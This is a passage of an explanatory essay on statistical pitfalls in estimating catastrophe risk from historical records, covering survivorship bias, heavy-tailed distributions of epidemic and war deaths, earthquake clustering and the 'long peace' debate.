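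The correction for missing eruptions assumes a constant rate and a smooth curve. If super-eruptions have a different mechanism from smaller ones, as Rougier and colleagues acknowledge they might, extending the curve is a mistake and some of the missing eruptions may never have happened. Geologists could test this by looking for the deposits. Recent records also need care. Rougier, Sparks and Cashman (2018) found in *Regional and global under-recording of large explosive eruptions* that the chance of an eruption being recorded varied by region and period even within the last 1,000 years.

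If no disasters have been recorded, allowing for missing records raises only the upper limit on their annual probability. An 80-year record that would have included only half of all disasters is equivalent to a complete 40-year record, so the rule-of-three limit doubles from 3.75% to 7.5% a year.

### Studying only the disasters

Investigators often compare disasters to see what they had in common. Suppose that at one type of chemical plant, one shift in 1,000 has an accident, and nine in ten accidents happen on overtime shifts. If nine in ten safe shifts also had overtime, the risk on an overtime shift is still 1 in 1,000. If only one in ten safe shifts had overtime, the risk is about 1 in 110. The accident reports would be the same in both cases, so investigators who read only those reports can't tell whether overtime is dangerous.

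Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how choosing cases by their outcome had misled political scientists. Several fast-growing economies, including South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, had tightly controlled workers and unions, and scholars concluded that this control had helped them grow. Geddes rated labour repression in a much larger group of developing countries and found that slow growers repressed labour just as often. Repression and growth did seem to go together among East Asian countries alone, but growth there was unusually high, so choosing the region was almost the same as choosing countries for their growth.

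Geddes also examined Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which is based mainly on those in France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that military threats from abroad set off a chain of events that ends in revolution if a country has certain kinds of landowners and villages. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that met these conditions and counted wars in which they were invaded or lost territory. Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 led to a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat, but Geddes doesn't count these against Skocpol, since a country can face a serious threat without losing a war. The seven defeats without a revolution are harder to reconcile with the theory, and a study of revolutions alone would have missed them.

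Accident inquiries are still useful. Geddes thinks studies of this kind are ideal for working out how something happened and for suggesting causes to test. An engineer who finds a cracked bolt in a collapsed bridge may be able to show from the physics that the crack caused the collapse. But to learn how much a cracked bolt raises the chance of collapse, the engineer also has to inspect bridges that are still standing.

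Such non-events are hard to find, because few organisations write reports on days when nothing went wrong. Having many safe cases also can't make up for having few disasters. If a feature has no effect and is present in half of all safe cases, there is still a one-in-eight chance that three disasters will all share it. An investigator who checks 20 such features can expect to find two or three that all three disasters have in common. The comparison also can't show that a feature causes disasters, since bridges with cracked bolts may fail because they are older or carry more traffic.

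### Markets that disappeared

Sometimes the failures are missing. *Survivorship bias* is the error of treating cases that survived as typical of all cases. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross analysed it in stock markets in *Survival* (1995). They modelled a market's value as a random walk with a floor at which the market ceases to exist.

Suppose many markets start at a value of 100, and each has an equal chance of gaining or losing 50% in each of two periods. A quarter of them end at 225, half at 75 and a quarter at 25, so the average is still 100. If the markets that fall to 25 close and drop out of the data, the survivors average 125. An investor who studies only the survivors sees average growth of 25% and no closures, although average growth across all the markets was zero and a quarter of them closed.

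If the swings were 10% instead of 50%, no market would fall far enough to close, so the average would be 100 with or without the selection. The investor would compare the two groups of survivors and conclude that riskier markets pay more. Brown and colleagues showed that survival can create such a false link between risk and return.

Survivorship bias can be worse in longer records. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* estimates that it overstates investment funds' returns by 0.07% a year in one-year samples but by 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Funds tend to close after several bad years, so more of the bad ones drop out of a longer sample.

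The remedy is to find the failures and include them in the count. *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann 2000) describes data that Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion gathered on 39 stock markets. From 1921 to 1996, US share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. This gap overstates the bias in studies that use only US data, because many of the other markets were small. Weighted by the size of each country's economy, the markets outside the United States grew by 3.39% a year, less than one percentage point below the US figure. Goetzmann concludes that survivorship alone can't explain why American shares have done so much better than safer investments.

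The gap was wider in markets that investors had abandoned and later rediscovered. For 11 emerging markets with older data, returns averaged 1.3% a year before the markets "emerged" and 23.7% afterwards. Some of the increase may reflect real improvement in their economies, but the older data can't show how much. Jorion and Goetzmann could at least look up what had happened in the bad years, because a stock market can collapse without killing the people who record its history.

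## Could the next disaster be far larger than any on record?

Even a complete record of past disasters may contain nothing close to the worst that could happen. Suppose three disasters of some kind are on record, and that such disasters are independent and the process that produces them doesn't change over time. The next one has a one-in-four chance of being the largest so far, since each of the four is equally likely to be the largest. After 72 disasters, the chance is 1 in 73. These chances are the same for every kind of disaster, but how far the next record is likely to exceed the old one depends on the *tail* of the size distribution, the part that describes the largest events.

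### Heavy tails and infinite averages

Human height has a thin tail. A few people are over 2.1 metres tall, but nobody is 4 metres tall. In a distribution with a *heavy tail*, enormous events are rare but not negligible. The simplest example is a *power law*, in which the chance of exceeding size x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The number a is the *tail exponent*, and very large events are more common when it is smaller.

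With an exponent of 0.6, the chance that a disaster exceeds a high threshold falls by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, when the threshold is multiplied by ten. Of 1,000 disasters that each kill at least a million people, about 250 would kill at least 10 million, 63 at least 100 million and 16 at least a billion. With an exponent of 2, only about 10 of the 1,000 would kill at least 10 million, and probably none would kill 100 million.

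A heavy tail also makes the average of a small sample misleading. Suppose 99% of disasters of some kind kill 1,000 people and 1% kill a million. The true average is about 11,000 deaths. But a record of ten such disasters has a 90% chance of containing none of the large ones, in which case its average is 1,000. Otherwise its average is at least 100,000, more than nine times the true average. These errors cancel out over many records, but an analyst has only one, and its average is probably too low.

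With a power law, the true average death toll may be infinite. Suppose we sort disasters into tenfold size bands, such as 1 to 10 million deaths and 10 to 100 million. If the exponent is 0.6, each band contains a quarter as many disasters as the band below it, but each disaster kills ten times as many people, so the band adds 2.5 times as many deaths. The total therefore grows without limit as we add bands. It also does so with an exponent of exactly 1, where every band adds the same number of deaths. The average is finite only when the exponent is above 1, because each band then adds fewer deaths than the one below it.

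The mean is infinite only in a model with no upper limit on the size of a disaster, and no real disaster can kill infinitely many people. In practice, an infinite mean in the model implies that the average size of recorded disasters depends largely on how long people have been keeping records. With an exponent of 0.6, a record with 100 times as many disasters would typically have an average about 20 times as high.

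### Extending the curve past the largest event

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events larger than any observed. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build dykes, and the same methods apply to epidemics, insurance losses and the rare outputs of a language model.

An analyst begins by choosing a high threshold, u, and setting aside every event below it, because small events are numerous and would otherwise dominate the fit. The next step is to fit a curve called the *generalised Pareto distribution* to the events that remain. It gives the chance that an event that has passed u exceeds it by more than y as

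(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, which is thinner, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible size. The analyst multiplies the curve's probability of exceeding a size beyond the record by the share of events that pass the threshold, which gives the chance that any one event exceeds that size.

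The method relies on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the part above a high enough threshold is close to this curve, whatever the part below looks like. The theorem assumes that the events are independent and come from the same distribution. It also describes what happens as the threshold keeps rising, whereas an analyst has to stop while there are still enough events to fit. The record above the threshold should be complete, or at least not missing events of some sizes more than others. The curve also has to keep its shape beyond the largest observed event, which analysts cannot confirm from the data.

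### The dispute over epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000 people, but the average death toll was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed 137.5 million, almost 40% of the total.

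Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics, and estimated ξ at 1.62, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.62. The standard error of ξ was 0.52, so a rough 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.4 to 1.7. Of the epidemics that pass some very high level, about 40% would also pass ten times that level if the exponent were 0.4, but only about 2% would if it were 1.7. The interval includes exponents above 1, which imply a finite mean, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data might point to one.

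An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so they capped the death toll at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020. They transformed the recorded tolls with a logarithm that moves the cap to infinity but barely changes much smaller numbers; the Black Death's toll rose by less than 1%. They then fitted the unbounded curve and converted the results back, which makes the average finite. They report an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the record.

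Their own curve seems to imply a much higher average. Their formula uses a scale that describes epidemics of all sizes. With the scale they estimated for epidemics above the threshold, it gives an average of about 57 million deaths. Roughly 70% of that average comes from epidemics that kill more than a billion people. Under the curve, about 1 in 90 epidemics above the threshold would kill that many, but none on record has.

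Cirillo and Taleb conclude that pandemics may threaten humanity's existence and that governments should prepare for extremes instead of averages. They know of only two other things as erratic: war deaths and business losses from operational failures. They object to comparing pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose yearly totals never jump a thousandfold.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fits equally well. Its tail is heavy, but it behaves like a power law whose exponent slowly rises with size, so the mean is finite. Corral simulated ten sets of 72 lognormal epidemics and found that they were indistinguishable from the real ones on the kinds of graph that had suggested a power law.

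A power law fitted the 21 deadliest epidemics adequately, those with more than about 360,000 deaths. When Corral included smaller ones, the lognormal fitted significantly better. This doesn't prove that the deadliest epidemics follow a power law, because one also adequately fitted the largest epidemics in the simulated lognormal data, 23 of them on average. The estimated exponent of a simple power law also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and it passed 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce this steady rise, but a true power law with an exponent below 1 generally would not.

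The disagreement makes little difference to the estimated chance of most sizes of epidemic. The table shows how many of the epidemics that kill at least a million people reach higher tolls, in the record and according to the two fitted curves.

| Deaths reached | 18 epidemics on record | Power-law tail with a ceiling | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| 100 million | 6% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
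| 1 billion | 0 | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The choice of curve matters much more for the average. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral's lognormal gives an expected final toll of about 109 million. The 18 past epidemics that killed at least a million people averaged 21 million deaths, and an unbounded power law with an exponent below 1 gives an infinite average. More than half of the lognormal's figure comes from epidemics that kill more people than are alive, which the curve allows because it has no upper limit. Small samples from a lognormal can also make the risk look too low. In one lognormal that Taleb uses as an example, 85% of observations are below the mean, and half are below 13% of it.

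Both curves depend on the same poor record. It has only one epidemic that began between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. Corral lists ten missing epidemics in Spain alone, each of which killed more than 10,000 people. To allow for errors and gaps, Cirillo and Taleb changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and in a separate test deleted up to seven epidemics at random. They repeated each test 10,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1. But historians are more likely to have missed small epidemics than large ones, and deleting epidemics at random doesn't correct that bias, as Corral points out.

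Corral still thinks a power law is plausible for theoretical reasons. In a simple model, each infected person infects R others on average, and an outbreak can keep growing only if R is above 1. As an epidemic grows, people take precautions, which pushes R down towards 1. When R is exactly 1, the final sizes of outbreaks follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Real epidemics are more complicated, so the model supports a heavy tail more than it supports any particular exponent.

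### Sizes and frequencies together

A size distribution describes how bad an epidemic is likely to be once it has started. To estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic of a given size, forecasters also need the rate at which epidemics start. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated both from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They wanted to see how diseases spread without vaccines or effective treatments, so they stopped in 1945 and left out epidemics that these had ended. They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is the number of deaths per year divided by the world population. Intensity has no fixed maximum because an epidemic can be arbitrarily short, so they did not need to set an upper limit.

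They estimated an exponent of 0.71, which is again low enough to make the mean infinite. The curve fits well over almost four orders of magnitude, but a lognormal can also resemble a power law over a wide range, so the good fit doesn't resolve Corral's objection.

Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of epidemic intensities stayed the same while the number of new epidemics per year changed. That number varied by a factor of nine. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 0.57% of the world's population per year. At the rate of new epidemics around that time, one at least as intense would occur every 91 years on average. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, the average wait is 400 years, or a chance of about 0.25% a year, which is between a quarter and a half of the insurers' estimate.

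The 95% interval for the 400-year figure is 332 to 489 years, which seems too narrow. It comes from randomly changing the recorded intensities by up to 50% and repeating the calculation, so it accounts for errors in recorded deaths and durations, but not for missing epidemics or a curve with the wrong shape. The estimate also combines today's rate of new epidemics with intensities from before 1945, when doctors had fewer treatments.

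Their 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime also needs care, because it refers to a pandemic eight times as intense as the one recorded. That is their rough estimate of what COVID-19 would have been without lockdowns and other controls. They expect a pandemic of the recorded intensity every 59 years on average, which gives an 82% chance of at least one in 100 years. They think environmental change might, within decades, triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would raise the 38% to 76%.

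A newer study of influenza, *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves*, models yearly death rates with a power law that has an upper limit and a tail that changes over time. After a pandemic's main waves, the tail is heavy at first, then gradually thins until the next pandemic. If this is right, a single curve fitted to all years would understate the danger just after a pandemic and overstate it later.

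### When the spread is unknown

Uncertainty about a distribution can make its tail heavier, an argument the economist Martin Weitzman made about climate change. Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail. If an analyst knows that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1, the chance of an outcome more than 5 above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst is instead 99% sure that the standard deviation is 1 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,100. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3.

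Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered an analyst who must estimate the spread of a normal distribution from limited observations. With a standard ignorance prior, averaging over every possible spread produces a Student t distribution, whose tail is a power law. If the mean is known and ten observations suggest a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the next outcome is more than 5 above the mean is about 1 in 3,700, almost a thousand times the chance when the spread is known. With 100 observations, the chance falls to about 1 in 800,000. The tail exponent in this example equals the number of observations, so more data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite number of observations.

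Weitzman used this result to derive a much stronger one, which he called the *dismal theorem*. His uncertain quantity was the logarithm of future consumption, a measure of living standards after climate damage. In his model, each equal step down in the logarithm multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption by a constant factor. Far enough into the tail, this value grows faster than any power-law probability shrinks. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then infinite, so the worst scenarios can dominate a comparison of costs and benefits even if they are very unlikely. As a crude illustration, he put the chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries at 5%, and of more than 20°C at 1%.

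Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem depends on treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. On that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is very expensive, so Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also argued that warming has an upper limit, which would cut off the tail of the distribution. From 400,000 years of ice-core data, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide could eventually warm the planet by at most about 12°C.

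Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he wrote that he cared more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of function to value consumption. His original paper had anticipated the proposal to add a limit, arguing that a limit replaces infinity with a finite number, but that this number may be huge and depends on where the analyst puts the limit.

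In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviewed the objections and found the one about infinite badness the most robust. Limiting the temperature doesn't help if consumption could reach zero at a temperature below the limit. The probability of extreme outcomes also depends on the choice of prior. The prior behind the Student t distribution is itself heavy-tailed, but Millner notes that another standard way of representing ignorance gives an exponential prior for the spread, which would make the probability of extreme outcomes fall faster than under any power law. Corey Dethier thinks that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree more about which possibilities should count in political decisions than about the evidence.

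Weitzman's statistical point holds even if the possible harm is finite. An analyst who treats an estimated spread as exact will usually underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. The size of this error depends on the prior, especially for outcomes far beyond the data.

### A new kind of disaster

Each of these curves applies only if the next disaster has the same mechanism as the recorded ones. A century of measurements can help engineers estimate the largest flood that rain is likely to cause on a river. But if someone builds a dam upstream and it bursts, the flood could be much larger than that estimate, and more data on rain would not have revealed the danger.

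The same problem affects one of Nordhaus's replies to the dismal theorem. Using falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, along with a second data set, he found tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. In his simplified version of the theorem, tails like these would usually be too thin to make the expected loss infinite. But the worst falls were in individual countries, often because of war or swings in commodity prices, and those countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid. A collapse that struck every country at once would leave no outside source of trade or aid, so the national data can't show how far consumption would fall.

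Engineered pathogens pose a similar difficulty. The historical curves describe diseases that nobody designed to kill. A designed pathogen might combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, or it might fail to spread at all. The 1.7% and 1.2% chances of reaching a billion deaths therefore don't apply to it, and its true chance could be higher or lower. An estimate would have to start from what biologists know about such pathogens and from who might be able to make them. An estimate for an AI takeover can't start from a historical curve either, because there are no past cases to fit one to.

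## Does a run of disasters, or a long quiet spell, show that the risk has changed?

Most of the estimates so far assume that disasters arrive at a constant rate. Even at a constant rate, disasters sometimes strike close together or stop for a long time, and these runs and gaps are often more extreme than people expect. People tend to doubt that the rate is constant when they see one, and they may be right, because rates do change.

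### How random events bunch

Suppose ten independent disasters are each equally likely to happen at any time in a century. The chance that every decade has exactly one is about 1 in 2,800. On average, three or four decades have none, so others must have two or more. The waits between disasters are also uneven. In a Poisson process, about 63% of waits are shorter than the average, nearly 10% are shorter than a tenth of it, and 5% are more than three times as long. If a disaster happens every 50 years on average, almost one in ten will come within five years of the one before.

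When German flying bombs fell on London in 1944, many people believed they were landing in clusters. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, tested this by dividing 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counting the bombs in each. There were 537 bombs, an average of 0.93 per square. The table compares the counts with those expected from a Poisson process at that rate.

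| Bombs in the square | Squares expected | Squares observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

Clustering would have produced more empty squares and more squares with many hits, with fewer in between. Clarke found no sign of clustering. About 88% of the time, random bombing would produce counts that fit the formula no better than his did. The mathematician William Feller later used the table to illustrate how randomness can look like clustering to an untrained eye.

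The one square in the last row took seven bombs. Random bombing at this rate has only about a 3% chance of hitting at least one of the 576 squares that often. Someone who noticed that square before doing the calculation might have concluded that the Germans were aiming at it.

Clarke had chosen his area because the average density of hits there was nearly constant. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, mapped all 2,420 bombs that hit the wider London region and found that the hits became less dense with distance from the centre. The inner boroughs south of the Thames had 3.8 hits per square kilometre, those north of it 2.4, and the region as a whole 1.3. A single rate works well within Clarke's area but would be wrong for all of London. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated the count on a similar area, using 532 bombs from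 wartime damage maps, and again found a close fit.

### Great earthquakes after 2004

Between December 2004 and March 2011, giant earthquakes struck Sumatra, Chile and Japan, and the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more reached a record high. Some seismologists suspected that great earthquakes were setting off others on the far side of the world. In *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, Shearer and Stark (2012) looked for evidence of this in records going back to 1900. They first removed every earthquake that came within three years and 1,000 kilometres of an earlier, larger one, because aftershocks would create clusters of their own. That left 75 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more.

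Nine of the 75 earthquakes fell within 2,269 days, a little over six years. At a constant rate, a period of that length would average about four. The chance of nine or more in a six-year period chosen in advance is about 2%, but 2004 to 2011 was chosen after the earthquakes had happened. When Shearer and Stark simulated 100,000 random records, about 85% had at least nine earthquakes within some period of 2,269 days.

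They also tested whether the whole record was consistent with a Poisson process. One test checked whether the dates were spread evenly over the 111 years, another checked whether the counts in 100 equal periods varied too much, and a third compared those counts with the Poisson formula, much as Clarke had done. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of data at least as unusual as the real data if the rate is constant. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. For earthquakes above magnitudes 7, 7.5 and 8, the p-values ranged from 7.5% to 94%. When they left the aftershocks in, two of the three tests clearly rejected a Poisson process for magnitude 7 and above, so the tests can detect strong clustering when there is enough data.

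Andrew Michael reached the same conclusion in *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (2011) and recommended estimating the risk from the longest possible record. Neither analysis proves that the rate was constant, because there were only 16 earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more, too few to reveal a modest change.

Shearer and Stark therefore relied partly on physics. When one earthquake triggers others, most of the triggered ones are small, but the worldwide rate of smaller earthquakes was close to normal after 2004. Nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism that would affect only the largest earthquakes. The recent earthquakes raised estimates of the long-term rate because they added events to the count, but that isn't evidence that the rate itself had risen. But the danger was above average near Sumatra, Chile and Japan, because a large earthquake makes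 others nearby more likely.

### Finding a pattern and then testing it

The quiet period before 2004 was more surprising than the cluster. For almost 40 years, from February 1965, there was no earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more outside the aftershock zones. Shearer and Stark put the chance of such a long gap at 1.3%. They still did not treat it as evidence of a change, because they had picked it out for being so long. An analyst can look for clusters or gaps, over short or long periods, and at any minimum magnitude, so almost every random record will look unusual in at least one way.

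To see how much this matters, they generated 1,000 random earthquake records and searched each for its most surprising cluster, trying 11 minimum magnitudes and clusters of 2 to 15 events. Because the records were random, any cluster that seemed too unlikely to be chance would be a false alarm. In 74% of the records they found a cluster that seemed to have less than a 5% chance of occurring, and in 30% one that seemed to have less than a 1% chance.

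The choice of cut-off can have the same effect. The seismologists Bufe and Perkins calculated that a 36-year gap between earthquakes of magnitude 8.4 or more had only a 0.5% chance. But their data included three magnitude 8.3 earthquakes during that gap, so a slightly lower cut-off would have broken it up.

Analysts can avoid the error by choosing the test before they look at the data. If they have already looked, they can repeat their whole search on random records, as Shearer and Stark did, or wait for new data. Waiting isn't practical for mass extinctions. In 1984 the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that extinctions of marine animal families had peaked about every 26 million years over the past 250 million years. They had tried many cycle lengths and found that this one fitted better than chance would explain. Astronomers suggested causes, including an unseen companion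 star that regularly sent comets towards Earth.

Antoni Hoffman objected in 1985 that the 26-million-year interval might come from the definition of a peak. The record was divided into geological stages averaging about 6 million years, and a peak was a stage with more extinction than the stages on either side. If extinction is equally likely to rise or fall from one stage to the next, the chance of a rise followed by a fall is one in four, so peaks will come every four stages on average, or about every 25 million years. This explains the average interval but not the even spacing of the peaks, which was Raup and Sepkoski's main claim.

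In 1987 the statisticians Stephen Stigler and Melissa Wagner went further and argued that the test was biased towards finding a cycle of about this length, even in records without one. Adrian Melott and Richard Bambach later reported a cycle of about 27 million years in revised data. But those data include many of the same extinctions, so they aren't an independent test.

### The long peace

Scholars call the decades since 1945 the *long peace* because there have been so few wars between major powers. Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) presents this as part of a long decline in violence. Clauset (2019) asked in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* whether chance alone could explain the long peace.

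Clauset used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The Second World War is counted in the first period because it began in 1939.

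Clauset then simulated histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed. Each kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a period as violent as that of the two world wars, with at least ten large wars in 27 years. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* quotes Clauset as saying that the long peace may have "simply balanced the books" after the earlier violence.

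A simpler calculation, for 1940 to 2003 alone, gives a much lower probability. With 24 large wars in 181 years, the average for 64 years is about 8.5, and a Poisson process with that average has about a 15% chance of producing five or fewer. The 62% is the chance of finding at least one 64-year period with so few wars anywhere in the record, just as the 85% for earthquakes covered every possible six-year period.

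The 15% may be too high, because the average of 8.5 includes the quiet years. If the rate up to 1939 had continued, we would expect about 10.4 large wars after that, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 5%. But this calculation treats the earlier rate as exact, although it comes from only 19 wars. To allow for that uncertainty, we can scatter the 24 large wars at random over the 181 years. Five or fewer then fall in the last 64 years about 10% of the time.

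The right figure depends on why someone is looking at this period. Someone who predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons or the United Nations would make large wars rarer could fairly use the 10%, but someone who noticed the quiet first should use something closer to 62%. Most people in the debate are somewhere in between. There were good reasons to expect a change after 1945, but the date also stands out because an exceptionally violent period had just ended. Starting a comparison right after a cluster of wars makes the following years look quiet.

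Clauset also estimated that, if large wars kept coming every 12.8 years, the pattern would have to last about another century after 2003 to become statistically significant. With no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already added a large war to the count.

### Did wars become smaller?

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, did find evidence of a change. They analysed the number of battle deaths in each war, not just whether the war was large, and looked for a *change-point*, a date at which the distribution of war sizes shifted. The most likely date was 1950, when the Korean War began.

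The date of the change is very uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The method picks a best date even if nothing has changed, so Cunen (2018), in *Wars and Whales*, advises researchers to also check the size of the change. Cunen and colleagues compared the upper quartile of war sizes, which only a quarter of wars exceed, before and after the change-point and found a significant fall.

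An earlier analysis by Hjort for the University of Oslo looked at the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found the clearest break in 1965, during the Vietnam War. Comparing the wars before and after that date gives a p-value of 0.7%, but this exaggerates the evidence because Hjort's method chose the date where the difference was clearest. A test that considered every possible date gave 6%, and a more general test found no significant change. Mathematicians at the University of York used another method and found shifts around 1910, 1950 and the early 1990s.

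These findings are compatible with Clauset's. A test that uses the size of every war has more information than a count of large ones, so it can detect smaller changes, but it needs a suitable formula for the distribution of sizes. A drop in the upper quartile doesn't show that a third world war has become less likely, because war sizes have a heavy tail and the worst wars are far above the quartile. Clauset's model, which assumes that nothing has changed, gives a 43% chance that at least one war in the next 100 years will cause as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

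The result also depends on what analysts measure. Pinker emphasises deaths as a share of the population, which is closer to an individual's risk of dying in a war. Hjort found a significant decline in battle deaths per head of world population. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are no rarer or smaller. An average person's risk can fall while the chance of a war that kills 20 million people stays the same, so someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe of a given size needs to count total deaths.

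In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller divided the number of conflicts by the number of opportunities for conflict, counting only pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. On this measure, he found no steady decline in the use of force after 1945, although it fell after the Cold War. He also found no downward trend in how deadly wars become once they start. Clauset points out that counting every pair would have been misleading. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, so if the number of states rose from 50 to 200 and the number of wars stayed the same, wars per pair would fall by 94%.

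### How long must a quiet spell last?

A test that finds no significant change doesn't show that there was none. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a change of a given size if one has happened. Suppose analysts are testing whether the rate of large wars fell in 1940, and that they know the old rate exactly and chose the period in advance. At the old rate they would expect 10.4 large wars in that period, so a fall would be significant at the 5% level only if there were four or fewer. If the rate had halved, the chance of seeing so few would be about 41%. It would be 11% if the rate had fallen by a quarter and 88% if it had fallen by three quarters.

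A range of plausible changes in the rate is more informative than the label "not significant". There were 19 large wars in 117 years and then five in 64. The 95% interval for the later rate runs from 14% to 133% of the earlier one, so the data are consistent with anything from a large fall in the rate to a moderate rise.

A spell with no disasters must last about three times the old average interval between them to be surprising at the 5% level, according to the rule of three. For a disaster that used to happen every 50 years on average, that means about 150 years.

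A quiet spell has to last longer to suggest that the risk has fallen if the old rate was estimated from only a few events. Suppose n events occur in S years, followed by t years without any. If the rate never changed, each event had a chance of S/(S + t) of falling in the first S years, so the chance that all of them did is (S/(S + t))ⁿ. With three events in 60 years, the average interval is 20 years. If that rate were certain, the chance of a further 60 years without an event would be about 5%, but the formula gives 12.5%. The quiet spell would have to last about 103 years for the formula to give 5%.

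| Events used to estimate the old rate | Quiet spell needed, in old average intervals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| Rate known exactly | 3.0 |

These figures apply to a quiet spell whose starting date was fixed in advance. They are too low for the longest gap in a record. If disasters follow a Poisson process, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 gaps is more than three times the average length.

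An increase in the rate can show up much sooner. If a disaster used to happen once every 50 years on average and the rate hasn't changed, the chance of three or more in the next ten years is only about 0.1%. Three in a decade would therefore be strong evidence that the disaster has become more common. A decade without one can't show that it has become rarer, because most decades had none anyway.

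### When causes should outweigh the count

With Bayes' theorem, people can combine a count with what they know about causes. Given that there were 24 large wars, the observed split of 19 and five is about 3.3 times as likely if the rate halved in 1940 as if it stayed constant. Someone who gave the halving a 50% probability beforehand should therefore raise it to 77%, and someone who began at 10% should raise it to 27%. So evidence that isn't statistically significant can still shift opinions, though 3.3 somewhat overstates the evidence for a halving, because people chose the date and size of the change after seeing the record.

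The prior matters more when the count would be about the same whether or not the risk had changed. Suppose a new barrier halves the rate of a once-in-1,000-years flood. Ten years without a flood are only about 0.5% more likely with the barrier than without it, so nearly all the evidence that it works has to come from engineering. Sometimes the cause of a change is so clear that nobody needs to wait for a count. After smallpox was eradicated, the old frequency of natural outbreaks no longer applied, even though the first year without a case was too short to show this statistically. A new dam upstream or a new generation of AI models can also suddenly make an old record a poor guide to the current risk.

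The causes of war are harder to assess. Pinker's case rests partly on the spread of democracy and trade, and independent evidence suggests that both make war less likely. But democracies can become autocracies, and alliances and trade can break down. Nuclear weapons may make leaders more cautious, but they may also make any war that breaks out far worse. An analyst who lists only the causes of peace will overestimate how long peace is likely to last.

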